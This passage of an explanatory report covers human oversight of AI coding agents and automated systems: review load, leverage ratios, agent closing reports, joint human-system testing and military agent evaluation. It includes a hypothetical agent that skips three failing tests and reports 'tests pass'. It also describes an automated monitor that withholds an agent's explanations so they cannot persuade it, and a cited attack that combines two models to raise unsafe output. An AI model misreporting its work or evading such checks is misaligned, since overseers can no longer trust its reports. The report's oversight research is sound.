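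*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers had the company's records of 196,212 pull requests and of who had used AI tools, and when.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, but AI accounted for only part of the increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same months and estimated that AI raised output to about 1.46 times its earlier level. The estimate is somewhat uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools.

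| | Before | April 2026 or latest |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in total | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing them | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Median size of a request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Requests reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Requests reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Requests merged | 91% | 85% |

Each reviewer had about twice as many requests, and the typical request was nearly twice as long, so a reviewer working the same hours had less than a third as much time for each line. Reviewers coped mainly by approving more requests without comment. The total number of requests had also tripled, so roughly nine times as many as before went without any human review.

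Quality didn't collapse, judging by reverts, which are requests that undo an earlier change. Their share of all requests fell slightly, and developers' own revert rates didn't rise when they adopted AI. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught the faults that people used to catch, or much of the human review had never caught any. But a revert happens only when somebody notices a fault and decides to remove the whole change. He et al. point out that revert rates miss other defects, as well as code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

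Reviewers elsewhere are stretched too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organizations, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had dropped by June 2026 to 36% of their early-2024 level on requests to merge code that used AI, and to 46% on other requests. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most requests a person wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review.

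Studies disagree about whether AI-written requests wait longer. At He and colleagues' company, they waited longer than other requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' requests were merged faster than people's on average, perhaps because agents got smaller and better-defined tasks. A request may be merged quickly because the change was easy to check or because nobody checked it, so a manager needs to know how many changes a person has read.

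### Work saved per hour of attention

Loosmore (2026), in *Leverage Laws*, proposes a ratio for deciding whether delegating a task to an agent is worthwhile:

leverage = human work displaced / (planning time + time spent on interruptions + review time)

All the times in the bottom half are the person's. Loosmore argues that a task requires a certain amount of information to pass between person and agent, however they arrange the exchange, so an engineer who saves time on planning will later have to supply what she left out, either when the agent asks or when she reviews the result. He leaves open whether supplying it earlier takes less time, which would have to be measured.

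Suppose an engineer has an agent change how a hotel's booking system stores dates, which would take her six hours by hand. She spends 20 minutes explaining the task, 10 minutes answering two questions and 30 minutes reviewing the result. She has spent one hour of attention instead of six hours of work, so the leverage is 6.

Suppose she glances at the result for 5 minutes instead of reviewing it for 30. Her total falls to 35 minutes and the leverage rises to 10.3, although the agent's work is the same. A manager who used the ratio as a target would encourage people to skip the review.

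The ratio assumes the task succeeds, as Loosmore acknowledges. To correct for this, the engineer can add the expected time spent sorting out faults she misses. Suppose one result in ten contains a serious fault, which takes ten hours to sort out if it reaches the hotel. A full review catches 80% of these faults and a glance catches 20%.

| | Full review | Quick glance |
|---|---|---|
| Her time on the task | 60 min | 35 min |
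| Expected time on missed faults | 12 min | 48 min |
| Total | 72 min | 83 min |
| Leverage | 5.0 | 4.3 |

The full review is now the better choice. A glance would be better if a fault took only two hours to fix, which is a good reason to review a change to the booking dates more carefully than a change to the colour of a button.

The ratio's numerator is also hard to measure, because nobody did the work by hand. Loosmore warns that people will overestimate the work displaced when the result looks plausible but is subtly wrong. The ratio is therefore more useful for comparing two ways of supervising the same task than for reporting how much work an agent has saved.

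### What the closing report must contain

An agent usually finishes with a short report, and the engineer may have to continue from it with little memory of the task. The developers Long and colleagues interviewed had started keeping files to help them resume the work, recording the plan, the decisions, what the agent had tried and what remained to be done. One developer read these files and no longer looked at the code.

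For the booking system, a report that lets the engineer resume the work would cover:

- **The task as the agent understood it.** "Store all dates in one format" and "store all new dates in one format" lead to different results.
- **What changed.** This includes anything outside the code, such as altered settings or a program that is still running.
- **What the agent checked and how.** "I ran 212 tests: 209 passed and I skipped 3" is much more useful than "tests pass".
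- **Decisions it made without asking.** For example, it may have assumed that old bookings use London time.
- **What it tried and abandoned.** Otherwise the engineer may spend an hour on the same dead end.
- **What is unfinished, and what to do first.**

An inaccurate report can be worse than none. Suppose the agent skipped the three tests because they failed, then reported "All dates converted, tests pass." The engineer moves on to the invoices. Two weeks later, some guests are charged for an extra night. Because she trusts the report, she searches the new invoice code first, whereas without a report she would have suspected the date code as well.

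The longer a report is, the more likely it is to contain a mistake. If a report makes 20 statements and each is 98% likely to be right, there is a one-in-three chance that at least one is wrong. If exactly one is wrong, checking five at random would find it only a quarter of the time. The engineer does better to check the statements her next step depends on, which here means running the date tests herself before she touches the invoices.

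Anthropic faced the same problem when it designed its automatic check. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead it to allow something it shouldn't. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and the output of the commands, the check did worse on cases where the agent had overstepped.

A person can't resume a task from commands alone, so the engineer still needs the explanation. But as with the drones' flight records, ordinary software can list the changed files, the test results and any programs still running. The agent then writes only about its assumptions and decisions, with a link from each to the relevant code. If the agent writes that the tests pass but the results above show "3 skipped", the engineer can see the contradiction before she builds on the agent's work.

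## Testing the person and the system together

When an agent reports that the tests pass, the engineer reading the report may not notice the "3 skipped" just above. Testing either the agent or the engineer alone can't show how often she notices it.

A person's and a system's separate scores don't determine how well they perform together. Suppose a drone's detector recognizes 80% of the people its camera films, a rescuer watching the same video also recognizes 80%, and their misses are unrelated. If either can raise the alarm, together they find 96%. If the rescuer looks only at images the detector has flagged, both have to recognize the person, and they find 64%.

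A system that does well in tests can also fail under real working conditions. The National Academies describe a machine-learning system that detected diabetic eye disease about as accurately as specialists in controlled tests but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. The reasons lay in the clinics' working conditions, and the researchers discovered this only in the field. No rule required a trial in real clinics, and developers didn't usually run one.

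### Setting up the test

A joint test starts with realistic work. For the drone search, the designer should watch real searches and interview rescuers, then build scenarios that include the radio calls and the colleague asking for an update. The participants should be the people who will do the job, with the training they will get, because testing two highly skilled operators during a quiet shift shows only the best the arrangement can do.

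The scenarios must include faults, some of them beyond what the system can handle, and must reproduce each fault's side effects. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) describes how designers and test pilots of the 737 MAX expected crews to deal with an MCAS failure by using an existing checklist. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also set off a series of alarms and wrong readings, so the pilots were already busy with other problems when MCAS acted. A simulation in which only MCAS failed would have been much easier for the pilots to handle.

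The team then runs comparable searches with the person alone, the system alone and the two together. Without the system-alone searches, the team can't tell whether the person is making the system's results worse. People remember a hillside they have already searched, so each participant needs a different one every time. If neither the person nor the system can do the job alone, the team can compare the new arrangement with the one it would replace.

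The team should write down the pass mark before the first run. If it takes eight independent measures and each has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck, there is a 34% chance that at least one will, and a team that is keen to launch will focus on that one. For the drone search, the pass mark might require the pair to find 90% of hidden volunteers and to do no worse than whichever of the two does better alone. It might also require all 30 operators to notice within five minutes that the detector has missed someone in a wood.

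### What to measure

| Measure | How to take it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Count the volunteers found and the time taken | A skipped strip costs nothing if nobody was in it |
| Time to notice a fault | Time from the start of the fault to the operator's first response | People who never notice have no time to record |
| Recovery | Record whether the search gets back on course, and how soon | A quick recovery can leave a gap in the search |
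| Workload | Ask for ratings, or add a small side task | A low rating can mean the operator has stopped watching |
| Trust | Compare how far people rely on the system with how reliable it is | An average can hide opposite errors |
| Awareness | Freeze the simulation and ask questions | The freeze interrupts the work and tests memory |

The weakness in the second row can make a bad result look good. If eight of ten operators notice a fault after 20 seconds and two never do, the average time for those who noticed is 20 seconds. The team should also report that only 80% noticed.

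Trust is hard to compare between studies. In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See defined it as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, considers that definition robust, but notes that researchers have dozens of tools for measuring trust. For a joint test, a useful start is to ask the operator to estimate the system's reliability in each kind of situation. An operator who guesses that the detector finds 70% of people both in open fields and under trees is almost exactly right on average, but will check too much in the fields, where it finds 95%, and too little under the trees, where it finds only 40%.

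Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, is the best-known test of awareness. The examiner stops the simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, blanks the screens and asks about the three levels of situation awareness. In the drone search, the examiner might ask where drone 4 is, whether it has enough battery to finish its strip, and which drone will land next. The examiner then scores the answers against the simulator's log.

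SAGAT can identify an operator who feels well informed but isn't. It can also give a low score to an operator who never memorized the battery level because they know where to look for it. Asking the questions while the simulation runs, with the screens on, avoids this problem but adds to the workload. The questions also show people what to watch, so the examiner should vary them and avoid freezing the simulation just before a planted fault. Skraaning and Jamieson argue that no measure of awareness has been validated enough for process control, which is a good reason to use SAGAT alongside the other measures.

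### A participant can be surprised only once

Operators watch the detector more closely once they have seen it fail, so thirty operators who each meet ten faults provide only thirty first encounters. The later faults show how well operators recover once they know the detector can fail, but the team has to report them separately.

If each operator has a chance *p* of missing their first fault, the chance that *n* operators all notice is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a miss rate of 10%, 30 operators would all notice about 4% of the time, so a test in which all 30 notice doesn't show that the rate is far below 10%.

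The usual standard rules out only rates that would produce the result less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>30</sup> = 0.05 gives *p* = 9.5%. The approximation 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three, gives 10% here. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| First encounters, with no misses | Highest miss rate the result allows |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
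| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Showing that operators miss no more than 1% of such faults therefore takes about 300 participants with no misses, or about 475 with one miss. A crew that works together counts as one participant, so 300 crews of three would take 900 people. The nuclear simulator study in the dispute over the lumberjack effect had eight crews, too few to support a claim anywhere near 1%, whatever the result.

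Even these limits are optimistic, because people in a test expect something to happen. The driving studies that the NTSB cited showed how many more hazards people miss when hazards are rare. It helps to run long, uneventful sessions before the first fault, but nobody can run a simulator for the months that might pass between faults at work.

Few organizations can find 300 trained operators who have never seen the fault, and testing five kinds of fault this way would take 1,500. It is more practical to design a system that doesn't depend on the 1% claim. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 searches and operators miss up to 10% of such faults, an unnoticed fault occurs at most once in 100,000 searches. An automatic check that catches half the faults would halve that rate, as long as operators don't become less careful because of it.

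### Faults other than a breakdown

The simplest fault to stage is a breakdown, in which the automation stops and the person has to take over. Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argue that so narrow a definition limits what experiments can explain. They reviewed three aviation events that don't fit it and proposed a broader classification. The test faults in this table are invented:

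| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | A test fault for the drone search |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | Part of the automation stops working or gives wrong output | The detector crashes, so no finds appear |
| Systemic | Functions, equipment and circumstances combine badly | The autopilot compensates for a weak motor until it no longer can |
| Breakdown between person and automation | The operator can't tell what the automation is doing or why | A drone climbs to save battery without showing that it has changed mode |
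| Human or organizational slip or misconception | People misunderstand or misuse the automation | The operator's training covered an older version |

Some systemic failures occur when automation works as designed in a situation its designers didn't foresee. Van Paassen and colleagues give the example of a Boeing 737 MAX that lost a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) in flight. When the cabin lost pressure, a device opened the cockpit door, as intended. The door slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it.

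A drone could fail in the same way by turning for home at 25% battery, as designed, just as its camera picks up a faint warm patch. No alarm sounds, because every part is working. The test should show whether the operator notices the patch and can keep the drone there another minute.

Two functions can also work against each other. On a Turkish Airlines flight in 2009, the autothrottle cut the power as if the aircraft were about to touch down, while the autopilot kept holding it to its descent path. The aircraft lost speed and stalled.

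Experiments rarely include failures like these. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and matched 93 to the classification. In 82 of those, many of them using similar takeover scenarios, the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode. Only two used a systemic failure.

How people think of the machine also affects how they respond when it fails. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* describes an experiment in which three-member teams took photographs from a simulated drone, with one member an actor playing an intelligent machine. When a location display failed, the two real participants worked around it by giving each other the missing information. When the "machine" misunderstood them, the only response that worked was to keep repeating the request, and many teams gave up and lost the photograph. Some participants assumed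 that they must be at fault because the AI should know better, a deference that would not show up in a test where only the displays failed.

### Objections to the classification

Fifteen commentaries responded to Skraaning and Jamieson. Chiou's main concern is that, after an accident, the label "automation failure" directs blame towards the technology and "human performance challenges" directs it towards the operator, while an organization that skipped a test or ignored a known problem may be overlooked. She also finds the categories unclear, because an operator may be unfamiliar with a system due to poor training, an interface that is hard to learn from, or often both. Chiou would replace the separate categories with labels that can overlap, so that everyone responsible for part of a problem would discuss it together.

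Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, argues that human-factors specialists should concentrate on how the interface conveys what the automation is doing, both when it fails and when it performs as designed. Endsley objects that the classification mixes causes with effects. Cooke would study how the whole team responds, including people and machines far from the original fault. In one simulated space mission, researchers staged an asteroid strike and tracked who talked to whom. They looked for sudden changes in entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the communication pattern was, as signs that the team had reorganized.

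Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they wanted to help experimenters choose realistic faults, not to model causes or assign blame, though they reworded some entries to protect operators. They argued that if the term covered every bad outcome, experimenters could no longer use it to decide what to test. They answered Mumaw that researchers need to know which failures recur before they can design an interface for them. They conceded that nobody has yet shown that the categories affect people differently, and said that their current experiments address this.

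Their defence is convincing, but only for choosing test faults. A team planning a trial needs a list of distinct faults so that it doesn't stage six versions of the same breakdown, and it can use the list before anyone settles the theory. Chiou, despite her criticisms, also thinks the list could help with testing. Her overlapping labels would suit testing better than separate categories, because a team could test a drone that silently changes height as both an interface problem and a training problem. None of the commentaries defended the usual choice of faults as realistic.

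### Testing agents in military command and control

In June 2026 the US Department of War announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that will scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised rigorous testing and oversight. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) ask how much confidence such testing can justify. They examined 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones.

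They start from the premise that confidence requires a claim, evidence, and an argument that the evidence applies to the system in the field. For agents, they consider the argument the weak part. Established methods assume, for example, that testers can specify the system's inputs, that repeated runs come from a stable process, and that a component tested alone will behave similarly inside a larger system. Agents undermine all three assumptions because they choose their own sources, accumulate memories and pass one another instructions in ordinary language.

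The paper's example "Three cooks, one broth" shows how the last assumption fails. A coordinating agent plans an operation by delegating supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three subagents, then merges their plans. Each plan is sound on its own, but the plans are based on different positions and timings for the same forces.

To illustrate with some invented details, the supply agent might send fuel to a battalion on the west bank of a river on Tuesday morning, but the strike agent's plan requires that battalion to be on the east bank by Monday night. The collection agent schedules photographs of the target for Wednesday, after the strike they were meant to guide. A tester who checks each plan separately will pass all three. If each agent independently picks one of two equally plausible timetables, all three will match only a quarter of the time.

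Staff officers might once have found the conflict while comparing their plans. The coordinating agent now compares the plans, so that human check is lost unless somebody rebuilds it. Richard and colleagues discuss several methods, including planting known errors where one agent hands work to another, to see how far they spread, and adding independent agents to validate each message. Validation catches malformed messages but can miss errors in well-formed ones. Every plan could also list its units, places and times in fixed fields, so that ordinary software could flag a battalion assigned to both banks at once. A joint test would then show the merged plan to trained commanders and record how many notice the conflict with and without the flag.

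Testing the components separately also reveals little about how the whole system withstands deliberate attacks. In an experiment the paper cites, an attacker who combined two models obtained unsafe output 43% of the time, although each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. Random variation also makes testing harder, because the same inputs can produce different plans. For seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Testers therefore need to repeat each scenario many times before they conclude that a change improved the system.

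Approval rates are as ambiguous for officers as they are for Claude Code's users, so Richard and colleagues recommend recording rejections and the reasons for them. Planting bad recommendations in a simulation, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, would help show whether officers are still paying attention.

The paper concludes that public evidence can't support a broad claim about how a whole system will behave, but narrower claims may be possible as methods mature. Testers might show that an agent stays within a defined mission, that software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they happen, or that variation between runs stays within a stated range. The researchers based these conclusions on documents and a dozen interviews, without testing any agents, and classified programmes may already do more. They also did not address whether a person can supervise such a system,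 which they call the largest gap. Closing it would require experiments with people. It would also require measuring the agents' behaviour, to give researchers a baseline for judging whether those people trust the agents too much.

### After release

A test result applies to one version of the system, used by certain people under a certain workload. The organization should decide before release which changes will end its validity:

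| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Software update | Cases the old version got right, and whether operators can predict the new errors |
| More systems per person | Time to notice faults, waiting times and awareness at the new number |
| New tool or subagent | The whole assembly, including conflicts between parts |
| New terrain, season or type of user | The system's limits, and whether operators know them |
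| Unexplained change in behaviour | The cause first, then any joint test it affects |

The last row matters most for systems that accumulate memories. In another of Richard and colleagues' examples, a system maintains a picture of the sea around a group of ships and passes it from one watch to the next. It carries forward its own inferences along with the original observations, and the relieving officer can't tell them apart. The system's behaviour changes even though nobody has installed an update, so a rule that requires retesting only after a new version would never apply.

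One remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the system as tested, including its starting memory, and regularly give it and the current system a sample of the same live inputs. A growing difference between their answers is a reason to investigate, though it may only mean that the current system has learned something useful. The copy needs to stay frozen because a baseline that updates itself can hide a slow decline. Richard and colleagues also suggest specifying the conditions under which evidence expires and naming a party responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

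The people need monitoring too. The National Academies recommend keeping a repository where users and supervisors record unexpected behaviour, and collecting regular feedback from users, including after updates. These reports leave out anything nobody noticed. An organization can fill part of that gap by reviewing a random sample of finished work and, where it is safe, planting faults to see whether people catch them, as airport security does.

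A miss rate that is acceptable in a small fleet can become unacceptable as the fleet grows. Suppose a delivery robot meets a particular fault once in 100,000 trips, and operators miss one such fault in ten. With 100 robots each making 20 trips a day, the fault occurs every 50 days and operators miss one every 500 days. With 2,000 robots, it occurs every two and a half days and operators miss one every 25 days. The miss rate itself may also rise if each operator has more robots to look after.

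The larger service can also learn from its own operations what would be too expensive to test in a laboratory. It will have its three-hundredth fault in about two years, and if operators noticed all 300, that record could support the 1% claim for its current staff and conditions. To know whether they did, the service needs a way to find faults that operators missed, such as checking a random sample of trips against the robots' own records. If an update changes how the fault looks to an operator, the count starts again.
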